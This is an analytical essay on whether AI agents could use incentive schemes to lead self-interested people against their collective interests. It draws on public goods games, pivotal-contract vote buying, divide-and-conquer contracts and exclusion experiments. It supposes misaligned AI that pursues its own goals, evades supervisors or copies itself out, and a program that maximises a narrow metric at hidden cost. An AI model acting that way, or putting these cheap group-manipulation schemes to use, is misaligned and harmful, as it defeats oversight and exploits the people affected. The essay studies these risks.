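# Whether AI systems could steer self-interested people to act against their collective interests

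## What is being asked, and what does one need to know first?

Steering people means changing what they do by changing what each of them gains, or believes they gain, from an action. Employers, tax authorities and shops all do it, mostly without harm. The question is whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could use it to lead self-interested people to act against their collective interests. The system would reward each person for a step that benefits that person, although the steps together produce an outcome that nearly all of them would have voted against. Economists have studied such situations among people for decades. AI is relevant because AI systems now set prices, choose what people see and, in a few places, hire and pay people.

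Suppose that thirty households draw their water from private wells that all reach the same aquifer, the layer of wet rock under the village. A buyer writes to each household and, without lying or making threats, offers a good price for every tank of water it pumps beyond its own needs. One household's extra pumping lowers the water table very slightly. If all thirty sell, the wells run dry within a few summers, and no household thinks the money is worth that. They would all vote to turn the buyer down at a village meeting, but no meeting is held and each household decides separately. Each reasons that refusing won't save the aquifer if the neighbours sell, and that selling won't ruin it if they don't, so it sells.

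### Who is behind the letters

The buyer may be an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as sending messages or making payments. It may need the water for a goal of its own that nobody meant it to have. Or it may serve a bottling company whose managers know what will happen to the wells. Or the company may have told a purchasing program to maximise sales and nothing else. The program finds by trial and error that letters to individual households work better than an offer to the village council, and nobody at the company thinks about the aquifer.

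*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides the risks of AI by who or what bears primary responsibility: people who use AI to do harm (misuse), AI systems that pursue goals other than the intended ones (misalignment), and interactions between complex systems that produce threats no single actor intended (systemic risk). In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, written at Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) ask which actor, if any, has bad intent. They arrive at much the same division, with a separate class for mistakes. These classes don't match the three buyers perfectly, because Shah and colleagues count as misuse only what a user does against the developer's intent. Their definition therefore excludes a bottling company that builds its own AI agent for the purpose, although the question covers that case. A case can also belong to more than one class. Shah and colleagues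 give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. An AI with a goal of its own might equally well work through a firm that only wants the profit.

The three buyers require very different assumptions. An AI that pursues its own goal must first have acquired a harmful one and must get past its supervisors. An AI that serves the bottling company needs only to be capable and obedient. The sales program needs even less, only a measure of success that leaves something out. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that capable AI agents will tend to reach easily measured goals at the expense of hard-to-measure ones. His example is an agent that makes a profit running an online business by using dubious practices. The state of an aquifer is usually harder to measure than sales.

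### Four players and eighty tokens

The village faces a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by one choice but all are worse off if everyone makes it. The standard laboratory version is the public goods game. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran it with groups of four. Each player receives 20 tokens and decides, without knowing what the others are doing, how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. Giamattei and Llavador (2020), in *Public goods game*, give the rule in its simplest form: the project multiplies the contributed tokens by 1.6 and shares the result equally among the four. Every member therefore gets 0.4 tokens for each token in the project, whoever put it there. A player who contributes *g* tokens to a total of *G* earns

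20 − *g* + 0.4 × *G*.

If all four players keep everything, each ends with 20 tokens. If all four contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player ends with 32. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 (the original 20 plus 0.4 × 60) and the other three end with 24 each. The table shows what one player earns in each case.

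| How many of the other three contribute all 20 | Earnings from keeping all 20 | Earnings from contributing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 1 | 28 | 16 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 |
| 3 | 44 | 32 |

Keeping the tokens earns a player 12 more in every row, so a selfish player doesn't need to guess what the others will do. Each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to its owner and 1.6 to the group as a whole. The dilemma exists whenever one person's return on a token is below 1 and the whole group's return is above 1.

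Economists use two terms for what goes wrong. An externality is an effect of one person's choice on others for which that person neither pays nor receives payment. A player who keeps 20 tokens leaves the other three with 24 fewer tokens in total and does not compensate them. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no one gains by changing their own choice alone. In this game, the only equilibrium is for everyone to keep their tokens, since a player who switched to contributing alone would fall from 20 tokens to 8. All four may dislike the result, and tell each other so, but none has a selfish reason to change their choice.

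Real players do not behave exactly as the arithmetic predicts. In Fehr and Gächter's ten-round experiments, cooperation took time to collapse. In the last round, between 53 and 75 percent of players contributed nothing and the rest contributed little. In another condition, players could spend some of their own earnings to reduce the earnings of others in their group. Selfish players would never pay to do this among strangers, but many players did, and average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 percent of what players had. Anyone trying to steer people through their self-interest would therefore also have to account for other motives, including anger at free riders.

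### The party that sets the rewards

Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules and rewards so that self-interested people produce a chosen outcome. The United Nations University's *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves* (2026) calls it reverse game theory, because game theory is used to predict what people will do under given rules. Governments have used mechanism design to allocate radio spectrum, and hospitals have used it to match kidney donors with patients. Three of its founders won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2007.

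The usual aim is to align private interests with the common good. In the public goods game, a benevolent authority could do that by paying contributors 0.7 tokens for every token they contribute. They would then get back 1.1 tokens for each one they gave, so they would have a selfish reason to contribute. But a buyer who wants to drain an aquifer can work out how much to pay people using the same calculation a regulator would use to save it.

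Economists call the party that sets the rewards the principal and the party that responds to them the agent. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the standard case: the agent puts in the effort, the principal gets the result, and because the principal cannot observe the effort, a rational agent cuts corners. Economists call this moral hazard. Since "agent" now also means a kind of AI system, "recipient" is a less ambiguous word for a person to whom a principal offers a reward.

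Work on AI safety nearly always treats the human as the principal. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) does so explicitly, with the person delegating and the AI acting. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "principals" for those on whose behalf Claude should act, namely Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Kolt treats getting AI agents to do what people want as a principal-agent problem in which the human is vulnerable, because the AI agent may know things that its principal does not. Proposed remedies also assume a human principal. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, for instance, discuss contracts that would pay an AI provider by results, so that it has no reason to quietly pass a difficult job to a cheaper model.

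In the village, the usual roles are reversed, with the AI setting the rewards and people responding. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, observe that AI systems already delegate to people quite often. Mostly an AI agent just asks someone for missing information or approval. But on RentAHuman, an online marketplace, an AI agent can post a task, choose an applicant and release the payment. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that such an agent may itself be acting for a human user, which makes it one person's agent and another person's principal at once. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), workers on that marketplace cannot tell whether a human or an automated system is employing them. Kolt cites the standard American restatement of agency law, under which a computer program can at present be neither a principal nor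 an agent. In the economic sense, though, an AI system can be a principal just as a firm or a person can.

In the textbook principal-agent problem, the principal worries that the agent will shirk. Here the risk falls on the agents instead. The thirty households are ruined because they do exactly what the offer rewards. The principal may also have the information advantage, since it knows how many letters it has sent.

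### How the steering might work

One way is to worsen an existing dilemma. Suppose an outsider pays players in the public goods game 0.2 tokens for each token they keep. A player who contributes a token then loses 0.8 tokens on balance instead of 0.6. This doesn't change what perfectly selfish players do, since they would have kept everything anyway. But it can affect players who contribute despite the loss, as many do in the early rounds of such experiments.

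A bolder outsider could use payments to create a dilemma where there was none. If the project multiplies contributions by 6 instead of 1.6, each contributed token returns 1.5 to its owner, so selfish players contribute everything and each of the four ends with 120 tokens. Suppose the outsider then offers 0.6 tokens for every token kept. A kept token is now worth 1.6 to its owner, slightly more than a contributed one, so all four keep everything and end with 32 each. The outsider has spent 48 tokens, and the players have together lost 352, even after counting the payments. The economic theory of contracts is the place to look for whether cleverer payment schemes could do the same for less money.

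The remaining way is to hide the collective cost without changing the payoffs. If the villagers do not know that their wells share an aquifer, each household sees only a good price. They do not realise they are in a dilemma, so neither loyalty to their neighbours nor anger at free riders affects their decisions. A principal can hide the cost by lying, but it may be enough to stay silent or to split a harmful project into jobs that each look innocent.

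Paying and hiding differ morally as well as mechanically. With an open reward, the recipients understand the offer, and the principal does not threaten to make them worse off for refusing, as a coercer would. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, but its boundaries are disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports that philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but leaves open whether everything between those two counts as manipulation. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, calls manipulation a form of power and says it is difficult to distinguish from the other forms. *Manipulative Actions* starts from the idea that manipulating people means leading them astray, and says this works through belief, desire and emotion. Hiding the aquifer works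 through belief. An open payment is harder to classify, because *Manipulative Actions* includes temptation among its examples, and a large enough sum is tempting. It seems better to treat payment and hiding separately, since a defence against deception, such as publishing the facts, does nothing against an honest offer that everyone already understands.

An honest offer made to a whole group can leave every member worse off, even though each is free to refuse it. In the sixfold game, a player who refuses the outsider's payment while the other three accept ends with 30 tokens, compared with 32 for accepting and 120 before the outsider came along. Each player can refuse only for themselves, not for the group. People ordinarily take consent as good evidence that a deal leaves both sides better off, but here four people consent, with full information, to losing most of what they had.

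### Harm to whom?

A collective interest is an outcome that all or nearly all members of a group prefer to the one their separate choices produce. In the original game, that outcome is 32 tokens each instead of 20. A biological interest is a person's interest, as a living being, in health, survival, reproduction and a habitable environment. The two coincide for drinking water, but they can differ because only a collective interest depends on what people prefer. A town's election can be unfair, though nearly all its citizens wanted a fair one, without affecting anyone's health. If all thirty households knowingly prefer the buyer's money to safe water, taking the money harms their health but no collective interest. People can also harm their own future selves. Anthropic remarks that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment, giving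 the example of media designed to hold attention. Such harm becomes a social dilemma only when one person's choice also leaves others worse off.

Now suppose that the village sells its water, keeps enough for itself, and leaves a town downstream with a dry river. At a village meeting, the villagers would approve this sale but reject one that drained their own wells. The buyer has paid one group to harm another, as people have long done through bribery and hired violence, and this takes no subtle design of incentives. Findings that AI agents hire people to commit fraud, for instance, are evidence about harm to outsiders. They do not settle whether a principal can get a group's members to act against their own collective interests.

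### What "could" means

Part of the question is whether any principal, given enough money, can get self-interested people to an outcome that they all reject. Researchers can settle much of this through mathematics and experiments with human principals, without any AI. A separate question is whether AI systems could find the recipients, work out the offers, make the payments and keep their promises over weeks or months. Zhu and Cai warn that showing a capability once does not establish how often a system succeeds. A system that succeeds only occasionally would be of little use in a scheme that needs most of the village to accept.

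Whether AI systems would do this is a separate question from whether they could. Shah and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they say that a developer may argue a system is safe because it cannot do the harm, but needs a different argument once it can. For an AI with its own goal, the answer depends on what goals its training has produced. For an AI that serves the bottling company, it depends on whether the company asks and whether the AI refuses. The sales program has no intention either way, so the answer depends on whether anybody looks at what its target leaves out. Thirty households are also a small group. The largest claim in this field is that people could give up control of their society through a series of individually profitable steps. That would require the same thing to work on millions of people, many of whom would have time to notice.

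## Can an outsider's payments lead a group to a result that all its members reject?

In the sixfold public goods game, an outsider spent 48 tokens to make four players lose 352. When a group decides by vote, an outsider who can make more elaborate offers may not have to spend anything. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, working paper 2000, final version 2007) proved this for committees in which every member opposes what the outsider wants.

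### Three neighbours and a developer

Three neighbours own a green space together. A developer proposes to buy it for very little and cover it with houses, which would leave each neighbour worse off by the equivalent of 100. The three vote at the same time, and the sale goes through if at least two of them vote yes. If nobody tries to influence their votes, they vote no.

Before the vote, the developer promises each neighbour 101 if that neighbour and exactly one other vote yes, and nothing otherwise. This is a pivotal contract, an offer that pays a voter only if their vote is decisive. When exactly two neighbours vote yes, both are decisive, because the sale would fail if either voted no. When all three vote yes, none of them is decisive, because two votes are enough. The table shows the result for one neighbour, including payments. The last column adds a payment of 1 for a yes vote that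 isn't decisive.

| How many of the other two vote yes | Voting no | Voting yes, no offer | Voting yes, pivotal contract | Voting yes, pivotal contract and token payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −100 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −99 |

Without an offer, voting no is weakly dominant, meaning that it never does worse than voting yes, whatever the others do, and sometimes does better. The two choices differ only when exactly one of the others votes yes, in which case voting yes loses the voter 100. The pivotal contract changes only that payoff, from −100 to 1. Voting yes is now weakly dominant, so all three neighbours vote yes. The sale goes through and each neighbour loses 100, but the developer owes nothing under the contract because none of the three votes was decisive.

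"All vote no" is also an equilibrium under these offers, since a neighbour who expects two no votes can neither change the result nor earn anything by voting yes. Dal Bó sets it aside because he assumes that people use a weakly dominant choice when they have one, as it protects them if somebody else makes a mistake. The same principle rules out an equilibrium of the original vote in which all three say yes to a sale they hate because none of them can stop it alone. But the reasoning is rather weak here, because a neighbour who trusts the others to vote no gains almost nothing by voting yes, and if all three agree to vote no, none of them profits by breaking the agreement alone.

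In a revision of *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2004) gets round this by adding a penny for every yes vote. The last column of the table shows the effect with a token payment of 1. Voting yes is now better by at least 1 in every row, so "all vote yes" is the only equilibrium, and the developer gets her houses for 3. Talking it over no longer helps selfish voters, because each gains by breaking a promise to vote no, whether or not the others keep theirs. Experiments can test whether real people would break such a promise.

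### Why a committee can cost less than one person

A developer who faced a single owner with the same loss would have to pay at least 100. Dal Bó's result is that three owners can cost her less, because each of them can lose the land without having agreed to it, whereas a single owner controls what happens to it. The developer only has to ensure that no neighbour gains by being the one who objects, even if the sale isn't worthwhile for any of them.

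The result holds for committees of any size and for any majority rule short of unanimity. In an assembly of 101 members, where 51 votes are enough, the outsider can offer 52 members pivotal contracts, which pay a member only if their yes vote is decisive. All 52 vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and nobody gets paid. The scheme fails under unanimity because every yes vote is decisive, and the outsider would have to pay every member.

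Dal Bó also applies the argument to regulators. Suppose a president threatens to dismiss a regulator, who earns a wage of 100, for approving a bad project. A firm then has to offer the regulator more than 100 for approval. If the president instead puts three regulators in charge and threatens to dismiss them all if the committee approves a bad project, pivotal contracts reduce the firm's cost to zero, even though the committee looks like an extra safeguard.

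The outcome can also be wasteful in the economist's sense that the losers lose more than the winner gains. If the houses are worth 20 to the developer and the neighbours lose 300 between them, the sale destroys 280. An ordinary purchase would never go through on those terms, because compensating the owners would cost the developer more than she gains. With pivotal contracts, the sale goes through however little she gains.

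Dal Bó suggests that this may explain why some interest groups obtain political favours worth far more than they spend on politics, around 10,000 times more in American data he cites. But cheap favours have other possible explanations, so a low price does not show that anyone used a pivotal contract. Also, if capturing a committee costs nothing, rivals should try to do it too. Dal Bó accepts that free capture disappears once a second outsider makes offers, but says it can survive if entering the contest costs even a little.

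### What raises the price

The developer doesn't expect to pay the 202 she would owe if exactly two neighbours voted yes, but the neighbours must believe that she would. Suppose they know what the sale is worth to her and ignore any set of promises that adds up to more than that. Dal Bó shows that she can still succeed for a trivial sum if the sale is worth a little more than the combined loss of two neighbours. She openly offers two of them the pivotal contract with the token payment, and offers the third a token payment for any yes vote. The first two vote yes whatever the others do. The third sees that voting no would change nothing, and so votes yes for the token. A developer who stood to gain only 150 could not use this scheme. The developer therefore benefits from looking rich and eager, whereas an ordinary buyer prefers to hide how much she wants the goods.

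If people believe her, she doesn't need to know how much each neighbour would lose. She can promise more than the largest loss any of them could plausibly suffer, and promising more costs her nothing because nobody collects.

Simpler contracts cost the developer much more. If her payment for a yes vote cannot depend on how the others vote, she has to compensate two neighbours in full to be certain of winning, which costs about 200. The cost is nearly the same if she cannot see individual votes, as under a secret ballot, and pays only when the sale goes through. The sale may still be wasteful, since a developer who gains 250 would pay the 200 and cause losses of 300.

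Uncertainty among the voters can bring the price back down. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) studies a committee of three in which each member privately knows their own loss, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer pays only for individual votes, and the members settle on whichever equilibrium gives them the best chance of defeating the proposal. These assumptions favor the committee more than Dal Bó's do. To be sure of winning by bribing two members, the buyer must pay each of them 1, for a total of 2, but bribing all three costs less.

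The reason is that a member weighs the bribe, *b*, against their loss multiplied by the probability that their vote is decisive. If the other two accept whenever their losses are below some cutoff *v*, that probability is 2*v*(1 − *v*), the chance that exactly one of them accepts. A member whose loss is exactly *v* therefore compares *b* with

2*v*²(1 − *v*).

This expression reaches its maximum of 8/27 when *v* is 2/3. If the bribe is higher, no cutoff can hold, and the only remaining equilibrium is for everybody to accept. Three bribes of just over 8/27 cost about 8/9 in total, while the members' combined loss averages 1.5. The buyer needs only two votes, but bribing the third member makes each of the others less likely to be decisive and so cheaper to bribe. Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that in larger committees the cheapest plan is to bribe at least about 1.5 times as many members as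 the vote requires, or everyone if the committee is smaller than that. The number to bribe rises as the members' losses vary more widely, and with enough variation the cheapest plan is to bribe everyone, however large the committee.

Conscience also raises the price, though less than one might hope. Suppose that voting yes costs each neighbour 10 in guilt, whatever the result. Dal Bó shows that the developer must then pay for the guilt but still not for the houses, so that all three votes cost her about 30. In general, if voting yes carries a personal cost of *c* and the sale costs each neighbour 100, she pays the smaller of

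3*c* and 2(*c* + 100).

The second figure is the price of buying two votes outright, which is cheaper once *c* exceeds 200. A mild dislike of doing wrong therefore protects the group only against outsiders with small budgets. Someone who would feel terrible about voting yes, or a legislator who would lose office for it, is a much more serious obstacle.

Agreements that the voters can enforce are the strongest of these protections. Suppose the neighbours sign a contract, before the developer makes any offer, under which anyone who votes no collects 500 from each of the others. Voting yes now means giving up 1,000, and by Dal Bó's formula the cheapest way to win rises to about 2,200. With a large enough penalty, the neighbours can make winning too expensive for any developer. They need enough money to pay the penalties and someone to enforce them, which many committees lack. Dal Bó thinks that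 political parties may partly serve as enforcers, since a party can punish members who sell their votes. A committee can also protect itself somewhat by reserving the right to change its voting rule.

### Winning people one after another

The village with thirty wells holds no vote, and no single household's decision determines the outcome. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) gives a more general model that covers such cases. One principal makes offers to many people, and how well off each person is depends on which of the others accept. In an equilibrium where everyone accepts, each offer must leave a person at least as well off as they would be if they alone refused, but it need not leave them as well off as they were before the principal arrived.

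In the sixfold game, a player who alone refuses the outsider's offer ends with 30 tokens, while one who accepts has 20 before any payment. The outsider therefore needs to pay each player just over 10 tokens, although each had 120 before she intervened. Her minimum total payment is about 40 tokens, slightly below the 48 she spent. No contract could bring that total near zero, because a player who keeps all 20 tokens gives up 10 whatever the others do. Pivotal contracts cost much less because a voter whose vote doesn't decide the outcome gives up nothing by voting yes.

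Segal expresses the principal's profit as the total gain of everyone involved, including herself, minus the sum of what each person would have by refusing alone. She can increase her profit by creating more value or by making refusal less attractive. When each acceptance harms those who refuse, she has a reason to push trade beyond the point that is best for everyone together. Segal's examples include a monopolist who signs customers to exclusive contracts to keep a competitor out, a corporate raider who would lower the value of a firm, and employers who ask workers to promise not to join a union.

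The outsider's plan can still fail, because people who would lose by refusing alone may do well by refusing together. Suppose three people each earn 10 by refusing the outsider's offer if both of the others refuse, 6 if only one of them does, and 2 if neither does. If the outsider offers each person slightly more than 2, there is an equilibrium in which all accept, since anyone who refused alone would earn only 2. But there is also an equilibrium in which all refuse and each earns 10. In his 1999 paper, Segal mostly assumes that the outsider gets the equilibrium she prefers.

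An outsider who cannot count on that can use divide-and-conquer offers, which are unequal offers that win some members for less because others have already accepted or will accept. She offers the first person just over 10, the second just over 6 and the third just over 2. The first accepts because staying free can never earn more than 10. The second can see that the first will accept, which makes staying free worth 6 at most, so the second accepts too. The third can see that both others will accept, so just over 2 is enough. Everyone accepting is the only equilibrium.

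| What the outsider can do | Offers (slightly above) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Get everyone to expect that the others will accept | 2, 2, 2 | about 6 |
| Make unequal offers, without influencing expectations | 10, 6, 2 | about 18 |
| Make only equal offers, without influencing expectations | 10, 10, 10 | about 30 |

Staying free was worth 30 to the three of them together, so in the last case the outsider gains nothing from dividing them. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studies the outsider's power to steer people towards the equilibrium it prefers and its power to offer different people different contracts. Removing these powers reduces trade when people are more eager to accept the more others accept, as in this example. It also usually reduces the waste.

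The first person, however, had 10 and now has slightly more. The second has lost almost 4 and the third almost 8, so the result is bad for the group, but not every member rejects it. All three would have voted to ban the outsider if they had not known who would get which offer, since the average payment is 6. Once the divide-and-conquer offers arrive, the first person gains from the outsider's involvement and has no reason to support a ban.

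The order in which the outsider approaches people can matter when those people differ. Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* shows that, for a large class of such problems, it is best to win people over from the lowest weight to the highest, where each person's weight reflects their place in the game.

The offers also have to be visible. The second person accepts 6 only because they know about the offer of 10. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can arise when everyone sees them, but not when they are private and a person who receives an unexpected offer still believes that everyone else received the expected offers. Pivotal contracts work even when they are secret, because voting yes is the better choice whatever the outsider has promised the others.

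Secrecy can hurt the principal in another way. Segal gives the example of a manufacturer who supplies two competing shops. Suppose the price starts at 100 and falls by 1 for each unit sold, so selling 50 units in total earns the most. If the first shop has already paid for 25, the manufacturer and the second shop do best by trading 37.5 units instead of 25, which lowers the price the first shop gets. The first shop foresees this and won't pay the manufacturer as much. Public promises would solve this problem, so a principal who wants to exploit a group may have good reason to be open about what she is offering.

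### Recipients who hold out together

In the cases so far, the victims failed to coordinate. *Contracts and Externalities* (Genicot and Ray 2003; journal version 2006) rules out coordination failure by assumption and finds that the recipients still lose. In its model, as in the example above, a person who stays outside the contract does better the more others stay outside. If the principal can approach each person only once, she first makes good offers to several people at the same time. She then approaches the rest one by one with much lower offers, close to the worst any of them could expect from staying outside.

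Suppose each of the three people from the earlier example is worth 8 to the outsider. She pays the first just over 10, at a loss of about 2, and then offers the second just over 2. If the second refuses, she can still win the third for just over 6 and make a profit, which would leave the second with only 2. The second foresees this and accepts. The third, now the only one left, also accepts just over 2. The total is about 14, even less than the 18 that the simultaneous offers cost. The expensive first purchase makes her later threats believable. If she had started with the low offers and the first two people had refused, the third would have cost her 10, more than the 8 he was worth, so she would have given up.

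When the principal can return to people who have refused her, many equilibria exist, and in some the recipients resist her for a while. Genicot and Ray prove that the recipients "must succumb in finite time", though the possible delay grows without limit as people become more patient. Even with long delays, the whole arrangement, including the years of freedom, remains worth clearly less to the recipients than permanent freedom would have been. The recipients in this model can coordinate their responses but cannot bind themselves to refuse, so the result does not cover a contract like the neighbours' agreement, which penalises anyone who sells.

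### When each person's part is tiny

Contracts as intricate as Dal Bó's are rare, and they may be unnecessary in a large group. Neeman (1999), in *The Freedom to Contract and the Free-Rider Problem*, describes how one party can manipulate a large group by offering contracts that encourage free riding. He argues that the law should sometimes restrict voluntary agreements for this reason. His first example is the exclusionary contract, in which an established seller pays customers to promise not to buy from a rival. The rival needs enough customers who haven't signed to cover the cost of entering the market. A customer who expects most others to sign therefore expects no rival to appear, so he loses nothing by signing and gains a small payment. If enough customers reason this way, all of them keep paying the monopoly price.

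Neeman's argument also applies to votes, and Dal Bó explains how it differs from his own. The buyer makes a simple offer to pay for each yes vote. A voter who sells is certain to receive the money but suffers a loss from selling only if their vote is decisive, which is very unlikely in a large electorate. Someone who would lose 100 from the wrong result should accept 1 for their vote if they put the chance of being decisive below 1 percent. To be certain of the result whatever voters believe about one another, the buyer has to compensate a majority in full, which takes about 200 in the case of the three neighbours. If she only needs success to be very likely, a large group can be far cheaper per person than a small one.

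The village resembles Neeman's cases more than Dal Bó's. A household that sells its water gets the full price and bears about a thirtieth of the damage it does to the aquifer. The buyer doesn't need to know anything about the other letters and makes no complicated promises. The main difference from a pivotal contract is that she actually pays for every tank. Her scheme costs little compared with the harm it does, but it ends when she stops paying.

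### Being paid into a loss

A promise of money can leave the person who receives it worse off. *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a game in which a supplier of an unhealthy product and its buyers each choose a high or a low amount. An outsider promises to pay the supplier 2 whenever it produces the low amount.

| Production | Consumption | Supplier earns | Supplier earns with the promise | Buyers earn |
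|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Low | High | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| High | Low | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| High | High | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Before the promise, the supplier earns 1 more from high production whatever the buyers do. The buyers' best response to high production is high consumption, so both sides earn 10. The outsider's promise to pay 2 for low production makes low production better for the supplier by 1, whatever the buyers do. But the buyers expect the supplier to switch and cut their consumption, so the supplier earns only 6, including the payment. The supplier loses because the buyers respond to its new incentive. Refusing the money would help only if the supplier could do so in advance and convince the buyers.

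The outsider can use this to extort the supplier, by demanding 3 in return for not making the promise. Paying leaves the supplier with 7 rather than 6, so a rational supplier pays, and the outsider earns 3 by threatening to give money away. This example shows that a payment can harm its recipient, but it doesn't show a group losing as a whole, because the buyers gain from low production.

Segal reaches a related conclusion for groups. If the principal can make her dealings with each person depend on how everybody responds, and can collect money as well as pay it, she does best by leaving the group with the efficient outcome and charging for it. A developer who would gain only 20 from building on the green space could demand almost 100 from each neighbour for not building. The neighbours would keep the green space but end up almost as badly off as if it had been built on. Segal doubts that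 this works in large groups, since it relies on each person's answer making a difference. He shows that in a large group where a few acceptances may get lost, for example in the post, each person's answer stops affecting the result and the inefficient outcomes return.

Ramírez and colleagues also tested their scheme on simulated players who learn by trial and error, shifting towards whatever has paid better. Contrary to the theory, the supplier declined to pay the fee, collected the 2 and ended with 6. The extortion failed and the outsider lost money, but the promise still moved the players to the outcome that was worse for the supplier. Threats may work poorly on learners who respond to immediate rewards, though such learners may be easy to steer.

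The supplier can defend itself if it can make binding promises too. It can offer the buyers 2 for choosing high consumption, in effect using the outsider's money to win them back. Low production with high consumption then becomes the equilibrium. The supplier earns 9, the buyers earn 15, and the outsider pays 2 and gets nothing.

This depends on the outsider keeping her promise, but once the supplier has refused to pay the fee, she gains nothing by handing over the 2. She could commit herself by depositing the money with a notary. Ramírez and colleagues point out that a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes payments automatically when set conditions are met, can serve the same purpose without a trusted third party.

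### The P + epsilon attack

In 2015, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a scheme closely related to the pivotal contract. Some blockchain systems establish facts about the outside world, such as the price of a currency, by asking many people to vote. Voters in the majority receive a reward, P, and the others receive nothing. Each voter is supposed to report the truth because they expect the others to do so.

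An attacker now promises to pay P plus a small amount, epsilon, to anyone who votes for a false answer, but only if that answer loses. If the majority tells the truth, a voter earns P by joining it and P plus epsilon by lying. If the majority lies, a voter earns nothing by telling the truth and P by lying. Lying pays more in both cases, so everyone lies, the false answer wins, and the attacker owes nothing.

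Unlike the sale of the green space, this attack harms the people who rely on the answer, while the voters collect their usual reward. The voters suffer only if they have a stake in the system's reputation, for instance because they own its currency. But the attack removes a practical obstacle to Dal Bó's scheme. Neighbours may not believe a developer's private promises, whereas a smart contract can hold the money where every voter can inspect it.

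### What the outsider needs

Such schemes can work only if one member's acceptance hurts others or weakens their reasons for refusing, no member holds a veto, and the members cannot bind themselves to refuse. Four further conditions concern the outsider.

1. She must be able to observe what people do. Dal Bó (2007), in the published version of *Bribing Voters*, calls the ability to reward decisive votes differently a key condition. That usually requires a record of who voted for what. A buyer of water needs only to count the tanks.

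2. She must be able to commit herself. Pivotal contracts and the P + epsilon attack rest on payments that she hopes never to make, and nobody will act on them if she can withdraw the offer after the vote. A buyer who pays on delivery has less need of trust.

3. She must be able to tailor her offers, either by paying different people different amounts or by making one person's payment depend on what others do. A rule that everybody must get the same simple offer would raise the price in the three-person example from 18 to 30.

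4. She must have, or appear to have, enough money to make the promises believable. With three neighbours, the most she could owe under the pivotal contracts is 202. In an assembly of 101 members with the same individual losses, it is 5,151, since 51 people could each claim 101. With ten million voters it comes to about 505 million, and she would have to convince them that she could pay it, even though she expects to pay none of it.

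## Do real people accept such offers?

The schemes in the previous section rely on people taking whichever choice pays them more and expecting everyone else to do the same. Economists have tested whether people behave this way mainly with Neeman's first example, the contract that pays customers not to buy from a rival. Buyers in laboratory experiments sign such contracts often enough to hurt themselves, but they demand much more money than the theory predicts, and they resist better when they can talk to each other.

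### Two buyers and a seller

In *Naked exclusion in the lab* (2011), Boone, Müller and Suetens ran the game with 198 students at the University of Copenhagen. Each group had one seller and two buyers, and the seller offered the buyers payments for signing. If both refused, the rival entered the market and each buyer earned 500 points. If even one signed, the rival stayed out, and each buyer earned 165 plus any payment they had accepted. The seller earned 50 if the rival entered, and otherwise 500 minus the payments. No student played the rival, and the instructions never mentioned one. The students played twenty rounds with changing partners and earned about 19 euros each on average.

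A buyer who signs gives up 335 points if the other buyer refuses. The seller gains 450 from keeping the rival out, so she can fully compensate one buyer but not both. The table compares the theory's predictions with the results for four ways of making the offers.

| How the seller makes offers | Predicted exclusion of the rival | Observed exclusion | Average payments when exclusion succeeds | Joint earnings of the two buyers |
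|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both at once | anything from 0 to 100% | 53% | 286 | 791 |
| Different offers, both at once | 100% | 59% | 254 | 755 |
| One buyer after the other, first offer public | 100% | 81% | 248 | 658 |
| One buyer after the other, first offer secret | 100% | 74% | 261 | 693 |

Two buyers who always refused would have earned 1,000 together, so these buyers lost between a fifth and a third of that. The seller did better by approaching the buyers in turn, but being able to make unequal offers did not help by itself, since the difference between 53 and 59 percent is not statistically significant.

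In theory, the first buyer should sign for 1 point or even for nothing, because he knows that if he refuses, the seller can still win the second buyer with 336 points. In practice, first buyers refused nearly every offer of 35 points or less. Sellers offered them about 185 points on average, and first buyers accepted roughly six in ten offers between 136 and 235. Boone and colleagues compare this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. People often reject low offers in that game too.

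Some buyers refused even when signing was certain to earn them more. After the first buyer refused, most sellers offered the second more than 335 points, and buyers rejected 25 to 30 percent of those offers. Perhaps they disliked the seller's tactics or felt loyal to the first buyer. When the first buyer had signed, the second had no bargaining power and received an average offer of less than 6 points.

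The seller therefore spent about 250 points to gain 450. Sellers who approached buyers in turn still averaged around 200 points a round, compared with 50 when the rival entered. When the first offer was public, sellers also paid less for exclusion as they gained experience over the twenty rounds.

The textbook divide-and-conquer offer, with more than 335 points for one buyer and almost nothing for the other, made up 27 percent of the unequal offers that sellers made to both buyers at once. It had one of the highest exclusion rates but earned sellers only 119 points on average, compared with 183 for all other pairs of offers. Sellers earned more when they made two medium-sized offers and counted on the buyers to distrust each other.

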